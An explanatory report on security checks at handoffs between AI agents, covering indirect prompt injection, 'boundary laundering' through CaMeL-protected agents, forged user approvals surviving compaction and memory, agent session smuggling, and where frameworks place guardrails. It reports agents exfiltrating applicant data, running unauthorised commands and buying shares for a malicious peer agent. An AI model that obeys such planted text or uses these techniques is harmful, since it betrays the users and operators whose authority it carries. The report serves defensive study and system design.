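# Safety checks when AI agents hand work to each other: must each receiving agent re-check what it inherits?

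## What one AI agent passes to the next

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps and can act on other software by calling tools, which are functions such as a web search, a database query, a shell command or an email account. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds to this definition that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next and may communicate with other agents. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that the number of tools ranged from zero to 37. Some of these agents had a tool for giving a subtask to another agent.

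In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task and gives parts of it to other agents, the subagents. Each agent has its own context, which is the text the model uses to decide on its next step. A handoff is any point where one agent's text becomes another agent's input. The inherited context is everything the receiving agent gets from earlier agents, whether in full, in summary or as a short brief.

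Chu argues that filtering the input and output is enough for a model that takes one input and gives one output. In a system of agents, text also passes between agents, so text that an attacker controls can enter through one agent and reach another that would never have read it directly. Chu warns that a single compromised subagent can spread harm because agents trust their peers. Checking everything again at every handoff is one option, but not the only one. A designer could instead scan text only where it enters and leaves the whole system, or record where each piece of text came from and use that record to limit what the text may influence.

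### A planted instruction

Suppose a support manager asks an orchestrator to summarise the week's complaints and email the summary to the head of support. The orchestrator has three subagents. The records agent can read the customer database, the summary agent can only write text, and the email agent can send email. The database holds 200 complaints for the week. In one of them, someone outside the company has used the complaint form's free-text box to plant an instruction to send customers' contact details to an outside address.

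This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the agent, but plants an instruction in content it reads to divert it from the user's task. One record in 200 can be enough, since the model reads all 200 as a single run of text, and nothing in that text reliably separates a complaint from a command.

Developers try to supply that separation by treating text according to where it arrives. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes principals, whose instructions count, from "conversational inputs", such as documents, search results and tool output. The principals are Anthropic itself, operators (the businesses and individuals that build on the model) and users. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but should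 not follow them directly. OpenAI's Model Spec has a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. So for each kind of handoff, it matters both what text the receiver gets and whether it arrives as, for example, a user's message or tool output.

### Four kinds of handoff

The first kind is a transfer of control along with the conversation history. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses "handoff" only for this case, in which a specialist takes over the conversation and is responsible for the reply, and contrasts it with a manager that keeps control and calls specialists as tools. A wider sense that covers both is more useful for security, because planted text can travel by either route. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the new agent sees the entire conversation by default. A developer can add a filter that removes older input or tool material, or can combine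 the earlier transcript into one message in the assistant role, which normally holds the model's own replies.

Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) likewise describes one shared transcript, in which the next agent sees what the previous agent said. In the reference documentation for the same framework, however, Microsoft notes that only user and agent messages are sent to the other participants, not tool-related contents. If the records agent in the example transferred control to the email agent under this scheme, the email agent would see whatever the records agent had written about the complaints, but not the complaints themselves. The transcript can also include replies in the user's place that the user did not write. In an experimental autonomous mode, the framework answers an agent's request for input with a default reply telling it to carry on, so that work can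 continue without a user present.

Delegation with a written brief gives the receiver far less. In Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build on the company's agent software, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context and receives only the text of the brief from its parent, not the parent's conversation, tool results or standing instructions. The subagent also has its own standing instructions, its tool definitions and usually a file of project instructions. The exception is a fork, which copies the conversation so far. In OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the guide to a beta feature in which a root agent creates subagents, the root agent chooses how much of its context to pass on.

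Under Anthropic's constitution, an orchestrator acts as operator or user for its subagents, so even a short brief carries the authority of an operator's or user's instruction. The email agent in the example would receive an address and some text to send. Unless the brief quotes the support manager's request, the email agent cannot know whether the manager named that address.

Agents can also message each other as peers, with neither in charge. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental version for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in which agents on a team write to each other's mailboxes. A related feature carries messages between separate sessions that one person is running. According to Anthropic's documentation, such a message contains only text, not the sender's history or files. The software labels the message as coming from another session,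 not from the user. The message cannot count as the user's consent, and commands inside it do not run. The receiver may still act on what it reads, within its own permissions, so a peer message carries less authority than an order but more than a document.

The last kind is the report that a subagent returns to the agent that delegated the work. According to Anthropic, the parent agent receives only the subagent's final message, not the files it opened or the tool calls it made, so a subagent may read dozens of files and return a paragraph. Anthropic's constitution classes this text as a conversational input, which makes it data rather than instructions. OpenAI labels each message between agents as a new task, an ordinary message or a final answer, and includes the sender's name. That name identifies the agent that wrote the message, but not the web page or database record the content came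 from.

| Kind of handoff | What the receiver inherits | What it does not see | How the text arrives |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Transfer of control | The conversation, in full, filtered or folded into one message | In some frameworks, tool calls and their results | As part of the conversation, mixed with the user's own words |
| Delegation | A written brief | The delegating agent's history and tool results, unless it passes them on | As an instruction |
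| Peer message | A piece of text and the sender's name | The sender's history and files | As a message that is not from the user |
| Returned report | The subagent's final message | The material it read and the steps it took | As data |

An orchestrator receives reports from the agents below it as data and sends them briefs as instructions. When it copies a sentence from a report into its next brief, that sentence becomes an instruction, and the record of where it came from can be lost.

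### Microsoft's guidance on handoff messages

Microsoft's training material *Design agent handoff message schemas* uses the example of a research platform at an investment firm, Contoso Capital. It lists seven required fields for a handoff message: a task description, a summary of relevant findings, the source agent's identity, a confidence level between 0 and 1, the reason for the handoff, the expected output format, and a time limit. The receiving agent is supposed to check that the message is complete before accepting it. The source agent fills in every field, including the confidence level, and no field records where the findings came from. In the example code, the schema appears only in the agents' instructions, so no separate program enforces it.

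A companion unit, Microsoft's *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation*, covers work handed over partway through. In its example, a credit analyst agent finishes analysing a company's debt, finds convertible securities it cannot value, and passes the remaining work to an equity specialist. The handoff message should have one field for finalised results that "don't need revisiting" and another for only the work the specialist still has to do. The sample instructions also tell the specialist to build on the earlier analysis and not to redo it.

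The same unit warns of "context collapse", which it calls the most common failure in long chains. One agent summarises its analysis for a second, which summarises that summary for a third, and critical details are lost along the way. These may include the user's requirements. Microsoft's rule is that agents should never summarise raw data more than once. They should return full structured results and let the framework carry the history. Even with the full history, the unit recommends a limit of three to four handoffs, because the accumulated text grows long enough to affect the model's performance and raise costs. Many agents also use compaction, which replaces their own long history with a shorter version so that they can continue working. Rombaut found seven different compaction strategies among the 13 coding agents.

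All of this advice makes sense for reliability and cost, since an equity specialist that redid the credit analysis would waste money and might introduce new errors. For security, the two halves of the advice conflict. Passing on the full record lets a receiving agent check the earlier work, but marking part of that work as finished tells the agent not to check it. In the complaints example, the records agent's results would be marked as finished, including any changes caused by the planted instruction.

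### Where a scan could sit

A scan is an automatic check of text, or of an action that an agent proposes, by fixed rules, a classifier or another model. Agent frameworks often call it a guardrail. Three rates describe how well it works. In an invented test, the company runs its scan over 1,000 old complaints after its testers have planted instructions in 20 of them. The scan flags 18 of the 20 and lets two through, so its miss rate, the share of harmful items that get past, is 10%. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless complaints, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Because harmful items are rare, most of the flags are wrong (49 of 67, or 73%).

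The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. If the agent ignores one of the two instructions the scan missed and obeys the other, one attack in 20 has succeeded, which is 5%. That figure depends on the agent and its permissions as well as on the scan, so a high miss rate may do little harm if the agent cannot send anything anywhere. A low miss rate can also mean more false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the 199 harmless complaints in the running example would produce about ten false alarms in a week.

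The example has twelve points at which a scan could sit.

| Point | What passes | Where it lies |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | The manager's request to the orchestrator | Entry |
| 2 | The brief to the records agent | Handoff |
| 3 | The records agent's query to the database | Exit |
| 4 | The 200 complaints, from the database to the records agent | Entry |
| 5 | The records agent's report to the orchestrator | Handoff |
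| 6 | The brief to the summary agent, with the complaints | Handoff |
| 7 | The summary, returned to the orchestrator | Handoff |
| 8 | The brief to the email agent | Handoff |
| 9 | The email agent's call to the email tool | Exit |
| 10 | The email tool's confirmation | Entry |
| 11 | The email agent's report to the orchestrator | Handoff |
| 12 | The orchestrator's answer to the manager | Exit |

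The planted instruction enters at point 4 and causes harm at point 9, with four handoffs in between. A scan at point 4 examines the attacker's own wording. During the handoffs, that text might become a copy, a paraphrase or one line in a summary. By point 9 there may be no instruction left, only an address and the body of an email.

A company may not be able to inspect all twelve points in the system it runs. In OpenAI's beta, messages between agents reach the developer's application in encrypted form. The application still runs the tools the developer has defined, returns their results and receives the final answer. A developer's own scan could therefore cover the database, the email tool and both ends of the conversation with the manager, but it could not read the briefs and reports that agents send each other.

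### Whether to check again, and who should do it

Whether inherited context should be checked again after passing an earlier check is a separate question from who should check it. The receiving model could do so as part of its ordinary reading, or a separate scanner could look at the text before the model gets it. Someone could believe that every handoff needs a check but that the receiving model should not do it. Someone could also reject repeated scans as a waste of money and still want each model to be wary of what it reads.

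Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to treat instructions in a subagent's report as information, which relies on Claude to check itself. Claude Code adds an outside check on the same handoff. Anthropic says recent versions scan a subagent's final message for certain patterns before the parent reads it. The scan neutralizes imitations of the software's own control tags and of the markers that separate turns in a conversation. It adds a warning line at the top of the message if it finds an imitated control tag or a mention of the permission settings. It never removes or rewords the subagent's text. Because the scan checks only form, it would miss an ordinary sentence in the complaints summary that passed on the attacker's request.

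According to Anthropic, Claude Code's default rule for messages between sessions compares the two sessions' permission modes, not the message's content, to decide whether to deliver a message or hold it for approval. Anthropic also says that when a member of an agent team sends its plan to the lead agent for approval, Claude Code approves the plan on arrival without the lead reviewing it, although the teammate's later edits and commands still go through permission prompts.

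Some evidence suggests that a separate checker is easier to make strict. Anthropic reported that, in its work on long-running applications, making a separate evaluator sceptical was far easier than making a model critical of its own output, though the evaluator still tended to be generous towards text from other models. This result applies only loosely to handoffs, because the work concerned the quality of web designs rather than security, and an agent that reads an inherited report is judging text it did not write.

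The two kinds of checker can also have different information. The email agent can compare a suspicious address only with its own brief. A separate scanner could compare the address with the support manager's original request, if the designer had arranged for the scanner to receive it.

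## How passing text along can turn it into a trusted instruction

Laundering occurs when text gains authority as it passes between agents because no record of its origin travels with it. One cause is a change in the text's role, as when an orchestrator copies a sentence from a report into its next brief. Summarizing can also give text authority. If the records agent notes that complaint reports go to a certain address but omits that this came from a complaint, a later reader may mistake the note for company practice.

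A change of role is easiest to study when every agent is strongly protected, because a failure then cannot be blamed on a weak agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built such a system from three agents, each protected by a defence called CaMeL, and it still sent private data to an outsider.

### How CaMeL protects a single agent

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on Simon Willison's proposal to split an agent between two models. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the content that tools return. It writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will call and in what order. The quarantined model reads the emails, web pages and database records, but has no tools. The program calls it like a function, for example to find an address in an email, and stores the answer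 in a variable. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that an instruction planted in the email can change that variable's value but cannot control the planning model.

An agent split in this way can still leak private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers an email while it has access to the user's private notes. Planted text in the email cannot add a tool call to the plan, but it can lead the quarantined model to quote the notes in its draft reply, which the plan then sends. To prevent this, CaMeL gives each value tags, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and updates the tags. Before each tool call, it applies security policies, small functions that inspect the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allow or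 deny the call.

Peters-Gill and colleagues concentrated on the plan rather than the policies. They ran their tests with no policies switched on, partly because any particular set would have been arbitrary. They tested control-flow integrity, which means that only trusted input determines which tool calls an agent or system may make. Untrusted data may still determine which of the plan's existing branches is followed. For example, if a plan sends refund complaints to one team and all other complaints to another, the data can affect which team receives a complaint but cannot add a third option. A CaMeL agent working alone has this property.

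### Three protected agents and one leak

Their system had an orchestrator, a database agent that could run queries, and a notification agent that could send emails and Slack messages. All three used GPT-5.2 as both the planning model and the quarantined model. The user asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of all job applicants' information on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the same data to an outside email address.

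The orchestrator's planning model wrote its program from the user's request alone. The program would ask the database agent for the records, have the quarantined model summarise them, and tell the notification agent to send the summary to Julie. The database agent's planning model wrote a program with a single query. Neither planning model received the planted text, and each wrote the same program as in a run without it. The text passed through these two agents as the value of a variable, which is how CaMeL is meant to handle it.

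The failure came at the next handoff. The orchestrator's program wrote the message to the notification agent by inserting the summary into a sentence. The notification agent treated that message as its user's instruction, so its planning model read all of it, including what remained of the planted text. The model then wrote a program with one call to send Julie the Slack message and another to email the applicants' data to the outside address, and the agent ran it exactly as written.

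Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for text becoming a trusted instruction as agents pass it along. CaMeL treats all user input as trusted, which is reasonable when the user is a person typing a request. But a subagent's user is another agent, whose messages can mix its own instructions with material it has read. Anthropic's constitution creates the same risk by treating an orchestrator as an operator or user for its subagents.

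Protecting each agent separately still helps a great deal. The researchers also repeated a known attack in which planted public data leads a database agent to open a private database. The attack works only if it changes the plan of the agent that reads the data, and CaMeL stopped it in all five trials. They then built a larger test, MultiAgentDojo, by dividing the tools of an existing single-agent benchmark among subagents under an orchestrator. Across five models, each tested on 949 attack cases, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL on every agent. The remaining successes were all on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all were cases of boundary laundering. In one, the user wanted to send two people feedback on their websites, and the orchestrator copied content from a website into its instruction to the Slack agent.

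For many companies, the drop from 12.9% to 0.2% would matter more than the remaining 0.2%. But the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, so the 0.2% mostly measures how often general attacks happen to cross a handoff. An attacker who targeted the handoff might do better. Peters-Gill and colleagues similarly caution that GPT-5.5's resistance to every attack, even without CaMeL, is not evidence that it would resist attacks adapted to it.

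### Why individual protection does not add up

A security property composes if a system has it whenever all of its parts do. Peters-Gill and colleagues claim that control-flow integrity does not compose in hierarchies where each agent calls the agents below it as tools and each subagent treats the agent above it as its user. They argue that such a system lacks control-flow integrity if it has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted content, even if every agent in it has the property.

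The proof needs two assumptions about what the agents are able to do:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction will make the agent call that tool and report the result.
- For any agent and any two of its tools, some instruction will make it call one of them with any chosen input, and then call the other with an input that depends on the first result. A subagent counts as a tool here, and the two tools may be the same one.

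The agent that has the untrusted tool is not alone in the hierarchy, so it must have a subagent or a parent.

Suppose the agent has a subagent. By the second assumption, some instruction makes the agent call the untrusted tool and then brief the subagent with text that depends on the result. The subagent plans from that brief, so untrusted content has influenced its plan.

Now suppose the agent has a parent instead. The parent can ask the agent to use the untrusted tool and report back (the first assumption), then call the same agent again with an instruction that depends on the earlier answer (the second). In the complaints example, the orchestrator might ask the records agent for the longest complaint of the week, then paste that complaint into a second request to find others like it. The records agent would now be planning from text that an outsider wrote. So one orchestrator with one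 subagent is enough for the property to fail.

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe their assumptions as mild, and those assumptions are hard to dispute. The orchestrator could not have done the task for Julie without being able to use one agent's answer in its request to another. The claim therefore exempts only single agents, systems with no untrusted tools, and systems that keep tool results out of instructions. The researchers' own extension, multi-CaMeL, does the last of these by sending tool results through a separate channel.

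The claim also establishes only that some instruction leads to a plan that depends on untrusted content. It doesn't establish that users often give such instructions or that harm follows, and even a harmless dependence counts as a failure under its definition. A hijacked records agent that can only read the complaints database could at worst read more of it, whereas a hijacked notification agent could send email. The claim doesn't directly cover peer messages, because the proof relies on one agent acting as another's user.

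### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew about this kind of failure long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the same directory held the billing records. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

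Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for a particular file. Similarly, the notification agent's owner had given it the power to send email, and it used that power for whoever had written in the database. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) draws the same parallel for agents that summarise untrusted content and forward it to a more privileged agent.

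The compiler received the user's file name as a separate input, so it could have indicated to the operating system whose request it was carrying out. The notification agent was worse off in this respect because it received the user's request and the database's contents run together in a single piece of text.

Hardy also considered whether the compiler should have checked the file name. It could not refuse all other directories, because users had good reasons to write to them. Refusing only the billing file would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and might hold more later. Tymshare's rules for opening files kept growing, and each new restriction broke some legitimate program. Scanning the brief to the email agent would have the same problem, because the support manager may want the report sent to an outside address.

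### When compaction loses the source

When an agent compacts its history, it hands a summary to its later self and to any agent that takes over the conversation. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists compaction as one of four routes by which outside content enters an agent's long-term memory. According to the paper, a model cannot reliably tell where each part of a mixed context came from, and the prompts that request a summary usually do not require the summary to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart. In the paper's tests on the agent systems OpenClaw and Hermes, memory attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average. Labels also disappear without an attacker. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that ordinary summarisers dropped the warning that a claim was unverified in 10–13% of outputs, and memory compressors dropped it in 36–90%.

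In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) traced part of the problem to ordinary program code rather than the model. Five of nine open-source coding agents turn the conversation into a single string before summarising it. In that string, only a text label shows whether a passage came from the user or from a tool. If a web page imitates the user's label, the summarising model cannot reliably tell the imitation from a real one. The other four keep the speaker's role in a separate field, which the content of a message cannot change.

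To compare the two designs, Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in tool output for all nine agents, making it appear that the user had authorised a command in advance. Three leading models then wrote summaries using each agent's real compaction prompt, for a total of 15 runs per agent. In the five agents that merge everything into one string, the summary recorded the approval as the user's own in 87–100% of runs. In the other four, the rate was 0%. The planted text often survived, but the summary attributed it to a document. In a separate test on pi, one of the five vulnerable agents, using the same words without the imitated label cut the rate from 87% to 6%. Together these results are strong evidence that the label caused the misattribution.

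An agent does not always act on a false approval. In staged tests with one OpenAI model, the agent ran the unauthorised command in 5 out of 5 runs when the conversation was about 26,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and in 2 out of 5 at about 263,000 tokens. The results were the same when the user had really given the approval, so the agent was more cautious about the command after a long conversation but treated forged and real approvals alike.

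Dabirsiaghi also ran the complete pi program, with a simulated developer typing ordinary requests. In the sessions with planted text, the agent first examined the command and declined to run it. After compaction, it ran the command in three of six sessions, compared with none of five sessions that differed only in lacking the false approval. In one recorded session, the summary kept the agent's security concerns but added that the user had since approved, so the handoff reversed the conclusion the agent had reached after checking the material properly.

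Summarising again did not correct the wrong source. The source that the summary gave for the claim stayed the same over five rounds of compaction in 52 of 54 test sequences. However, the software still holds the user's real messages, so a program can check whether they support each statement that a summary attributes to the user. This check caught 77% of the laundered claims and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate ones, but Dabirsiaghi did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

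These results show the mechanism more clearly than they show how often it would cause harm. Most of the runs used invented conversations and an agent with no permission prompts, and the tests of whether a command ran had only three to six runs each. Another model, Claude Opus 5, refused to write the summary in 10 of 18 attempts. An agent whose network access is blocked could not have fetched the command's code, whatever its memory contained.

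### Stored as the user's wish, but not yet acted on

With long-term memory, an agent can read outside content in one task and act on it in another. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in two stages in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. In an earlier task, an agent reads outside content, such as a web page, and a model condenses what the agent saw into a short memory. In a later task, the agent retrieves that memory and may take a risky action that its user has not authorised, such as making a purchase or changing a password. The researchers measured the attack success rate in the later task and a laundering rate, which is the share of cases in which the memory presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed.

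The two rates can differ widely. When the small model Qwen2.5-3B wrote the memories in scenarios based on the AgentDojo benchmark, the attack success rate was 0.083 (8 unauthorised actions in 96 malicious cases) and the laundering rate was 0.990 (95 memories with a false source).

A scanner that looked only for harmful actions would have found nothing in 88 of the 96 cases. One that searched the stored memories for signs of an attack would also have found little, because the rewriting can remove the attacker's phrasing and leave a plausible remark about the user's habits. The problem with such a memory is its source, which its text no longer shows. When Xu and colleagues applied a filter for prompt injection to the rewritten memories in their main comparison, the attack success rate did not change. On cases drawn from recorded agent runs, a filter for unsafe content lowered the rate from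 1.000 to 0.518, but it also blocked 23% of the legitimate actions.

Some of these memories may never match a later task, so a laundering rate of 0.990 does not mean that 99% of them will eventually cause harm. But the attack success rate of 0.083 is a poor guide to how dangerous they are, because it was specific to one model's wording. The rate was 0.490 when a larger model from the same family wrote the memories for the same scenarios. Most of the models in the study were small and openly available, and the researchers did not test agents that pass authority to one another. Extending the findings from a single agent's memory to handoffs between agents is therefore an inference, though a small one if several agents read the same memory.

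Newer models show a similar gap between storing an instruction and obeying it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna a series of tasks, planted an instruction in the first task, and tracked it through five memory systems.

| Memory system | Stored, at least in part | Obeyed at once | Obeyed in at least one later task |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A-MEM | 99% | 25% | 46% |
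| Graphiti | 98% | 23% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 24% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 21% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 23% | 39% |

Yang and colleagues counted an instruction as stored if any recognisable part of it survived, so the second column does not measure the laundering rate. The last column is more informative. With A-MEM and Memora, more runs went wrong in a later task than in the task where the agent first read the instruction. A test that stopped after the first task would have missed the later failures.

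*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, argues that even legitimate information becomes unsafe when an agent reuses it with more authority, or for longer, than the original situation justified. It describes how "an observation becomes evidence, evidence becomes instruction", and instruction becomes standing policy. The survey recommends looking for the step at which the text's role changed, which may be neither where the text entered nor where the harm occurred.

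### A disclosed case: agent session smuggling

In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an attack on agents that communicate through Agent2Agent, an open protocol that lets agents from different vendors and organisations work together. The researchers built a financial assistant, which served the user and could buy shares, and a research assistant run by the attacker. The user asked for news about the AI market, and the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant.

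Before returning the news, the research assistant sent extra messages within the same session. In one demonstration, these looked like requests for clarification, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tool descriptions and the user's earlier conversation. In another, the financial assistant bought 10 shares the user had not ordered. A user of a typical chat product would have seen only the news summary. Unit 42 calls the technique "agent session smuggling".

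The financial assistant was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The user had given it the power to trade, and it used that power on behalf of a helper it had consulted about the news. The attacker ran one of the agents and could adapt each message to the last reply, so the attack did not depend on planted text surviving a summary. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a related disclosure about a commercial product, ServiceNow's Now Assist, in which agents with few privileges could enlist more privileged ones to extract data.

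Session smuggling exploits the trust that one agent places in another over a series of messages. Unit 42 found no flaw in the protocol and had not seen the technique used in a real attack. It considers the risk lower where a single administrator controls all the agents. Unit 42 recommends that agents prove their identity with signed credentials, but acknowledges that this would not stop an attacker from subverting a trusted agent. For sensitive actions such as a trade, it recommends asking the user for approval through a separate channel that the model cannot influence.

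## The case for scanning only where text enters and leaves the system

Of the twelve points in the complaints example, six are handoffs between agents and six are at the edge of the system. On this view, the company should scan text at the edge and let its agents pass text to each other without scanning it. The edge includes every exchange with the database and the email tool, as well as the conversation with the support manager. The company should also restrict risky actions, for example by making the email tool block any address outside the company unless a person approves it.

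Scanning unchanged text a second time adds nothing. If the orchestrator copies a complaint word for word into a brief, a scanner that judges only the text will repeat the verdict it gave when the complaint left the database. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a scanner that compares text with a fixed list of attack phrases. It also reports that removing the later scans made little difference against attacks in the user's own request. A scanner built on a language model may change its verdict from one run to the next, but the company could run it twice on the original complaint, where the attacker's wording is still intact.

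Internal scans also add delay if each agent has to wait for a verdict before it starts.

The argument from harm is stronger than either of these. Harm follows only when an agent acts, for example by sending an email, or gives an answer, not when text passes from the records agent to the orchestrator. A company that controls actions and answers can therefore tolerate a misled agent in between. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies this idea to agents that issue refunds and change orders. The language model proposes an action, and a separate program decides whether to allow it under formal rules. That decision may depend on the order's state, earlier actions, what the user has seen and whether the user authorised the change, none of which is available to a scanner that reads only a brief.

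### OpenAI's guardrails along a chain of agents

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, comes close to this arrangement. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a chain of agents runs input guardrails only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer. A tool guardrail covers only the tools a developer has attached it to.

Suppose the company builds the complaints system as a chain in which each agent transfers control to the next, and the company writes its own functions for the database query and the email. The checks would then run at the following points.

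| Step | Check that can run |
| :- | :- |
| The manager's request reaches the orchestrator | The orchestrator's input guardrails |
| The orchestrator transfers control to the records agent | None |
| The records agent queries the database and reads the result | Tool guardrails before and after the query, if attached |
| The records agent transfers control to the summary agent | None |
| The summary agent transfers control to the email agent | None |
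| The email agent calls the email tool | Tool guardrails, if attached, and human approval, if required |
| The email agent answers the manager | The email agent's output guardrails |

None of the three transfers is scanned. The Python version of *Guardrails* explains that tool guardrails do not apply to the handoff call, because the software processes handoffs separately from ordinary tools. A developer could also attach guardrails that never run in this chain, such as input guardrails on the email agent or output guardrails on the orchestrator, because the email agent gives the final answer.

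If the developer attached no check to the database tool, the planted instruction would pass through two transfers unchecked. It could next be caught at the email tool. If that tool had no guardrail or approval step either, the next check would be on the answer to the manager, after the email had been sent.

OpenAI's *Guardrails* notes that tool guardrails do not cover hosted tools, which in the Python version include web search and file search, or built-in tools such as the shell tool. A web page can therefore enter the system without passing a tool guardrail. Input guardrails run alongside the agent by default to save time, so the agent may already have used a tool when a guardrail flags the input. A developer can make the agent wait for the check to finish.

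Guardrail coverage is less clear when an orchestrator keeps control and calls its subagents as tools. OpenAI's guardrail guides do not state whether a subagent's own input guardrails run in that case. According to the Python guide, the standard method for turning an agent into a tool does not currently offer tool-guardrail options directly.

OpenAI explains these rules by saying that input guardrails are meant for user input, and that developers attach guardrails to agents because different agents often need different ones. Its example is a cheap model that stops people from using a customer support agent for maths homework. There is little reason to run such a check on messages between agents, and OpenAI is not claiming that those messages are safe by letting them skip it.

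For workflows with managers, handoffs or delegated specialists, OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect rather than rely only on the guardrails of the first and last agents. For authorised cybersecurity work, it also recommends that a separate reviewer receive the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it, and that the system refuse the action if the reviewer is unavailable. OpenAI's software can also pause a tool call for human approval after a handoff or inside a nested agent.

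### Defaults in two other frameworks

Microsoft's platform for building agents, Foundry, supports scans at four points: user input, tool calls, tool responses and the final output. Microsoft lists no separate point for messages between agents, but it defines user input as the prompt sent to a model or agent, which might cover a brief from another agent. The two tool scans are still in preview and run only if the agent's guardrail includes them. An agent inherits its underlying model's guardrail unless it has its own, which replaces the model's completely, including any stricter settings. Like OpenAI, Microsoft recommends tailoring guardrails to each agent.

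LangChain's Deep Agents software, which lets an agent delegate to subagents, relies more on limiting what each subagent receives. By default, a subagent sees only its task description, and the parent receives the unaltered text of the subagent's last message. LangChain presents this isolation mainly as a way to keep the parent's context short. LangChain's *SubAgent* describes default components for every subagent, and the ones it names manage files and summarise long histories. A developer can add other components, require human approval for particular tools and give each subagent only the tools it needs.

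These defaults leave developers much of the work of restricting actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares several frameworks, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and finds that none automatically narrows an agent's authority at a handoff. So a company that doesn't scan its handoffs must set the limits on its email tool itself.

### One check just before the reply

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argues for a single check at the end. Just before the user receives the agent's reply, a small language model reads the agent's whole trajectory: the user's input, the tool calls, their results and the draft reply. Some failures become visible only after several tool calls, so checking the full record may catch failures that checking one step would miss.

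The paper also gives two practical reasons. A long task may involve hundreds of tool calls in sequence, and checking after each one would make the agent noticeably slower. Frameworks differ in where they let developers insert a check, but the common ones all allow one just before the reply.

The reported speeds support the concern about delay, at least for checkers that write an analysis before giving a verdict. The larger AgentDoG model works this way and took roughly 8 to 10 seconds on average to produce both. Running it after each of 100 tool calls would add about 15 minutes. Llama-Guard-3-8B, which answers in a few tokens, took about a tenth of a second, so delay is a much weaker objection to classifiers that give short answers.

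The researchers tested the check on an OpenClaw agent and measured how often an unsafe reply still reached the user. The sizes in the table are in billions of parameters.

| Test set | Cases | No check | Qwen3Guard (4B) | Llama Guard (8B) | AgentDoG 1.5 (0.8B) | AgentDoG 1.5 (4B) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| ClawSafety | 16 | 56% | 44% | 25% | 25% | 19% |
| AgentHazard | 260 | 42% | 42% | 42% | 29% | 27% |
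| CIK-Bench | 35 | 94% | 91% | 40% | 86% | 43% |

AgentHazard gives the best evidence for reading the whole trajectory, because it is the largest set and the two other guard models stopped nothing there. Even so, more than a quarter of cases ended in an unsafe reply. The comparison reports no false-alarm rate, so it does not show how many safe replies the checkers would have withheld.

The researchers also chose cases in which the harm could still be stopped at the reply. In the AgentHazard cases, for example, the reply leaked hidden instructions or other internal information. They kept only 35 cases from CIK-Bench because many of its attacks do their harm earlier, through actions outside the conversation. In the complaints example, a check before the reply would come at point 12, after the customers' contact details had left at point 9. *AgentDoG 1.5* acknowledges this limit and recommends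 adding permission rules, human approval for high-risk actions, and selective checks when agents use tools.

### The end-to-end argument

Network designers faced a similar choice decades ago. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) asked how to move a file from one computer to another without damaging it. A disk may misread the file, software may copy it wrongly, the network may lose or alter part of it, or a computer may crash. A designer could add safeguards to every step, or could have the receiving computer read the copy back from its disk, calculate a checksum (a short value derived from the contents) and send it back to be compared with the original's. If the two differ, the transfer starts again.

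That final comparison would be necessary even if the network were perfectly reliable, because the other faults would remain. Checks inside the network can improve performance by reducing retries, but they cannot guarantee a correct copy. Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at MIT that checked data on each hop between gateways, the computers that linked its parts. One gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data internally. The checks covered only the hops, so they missed the fault, which corrupted an operating system's source files. The owners had to compare the files by hand with old listings.

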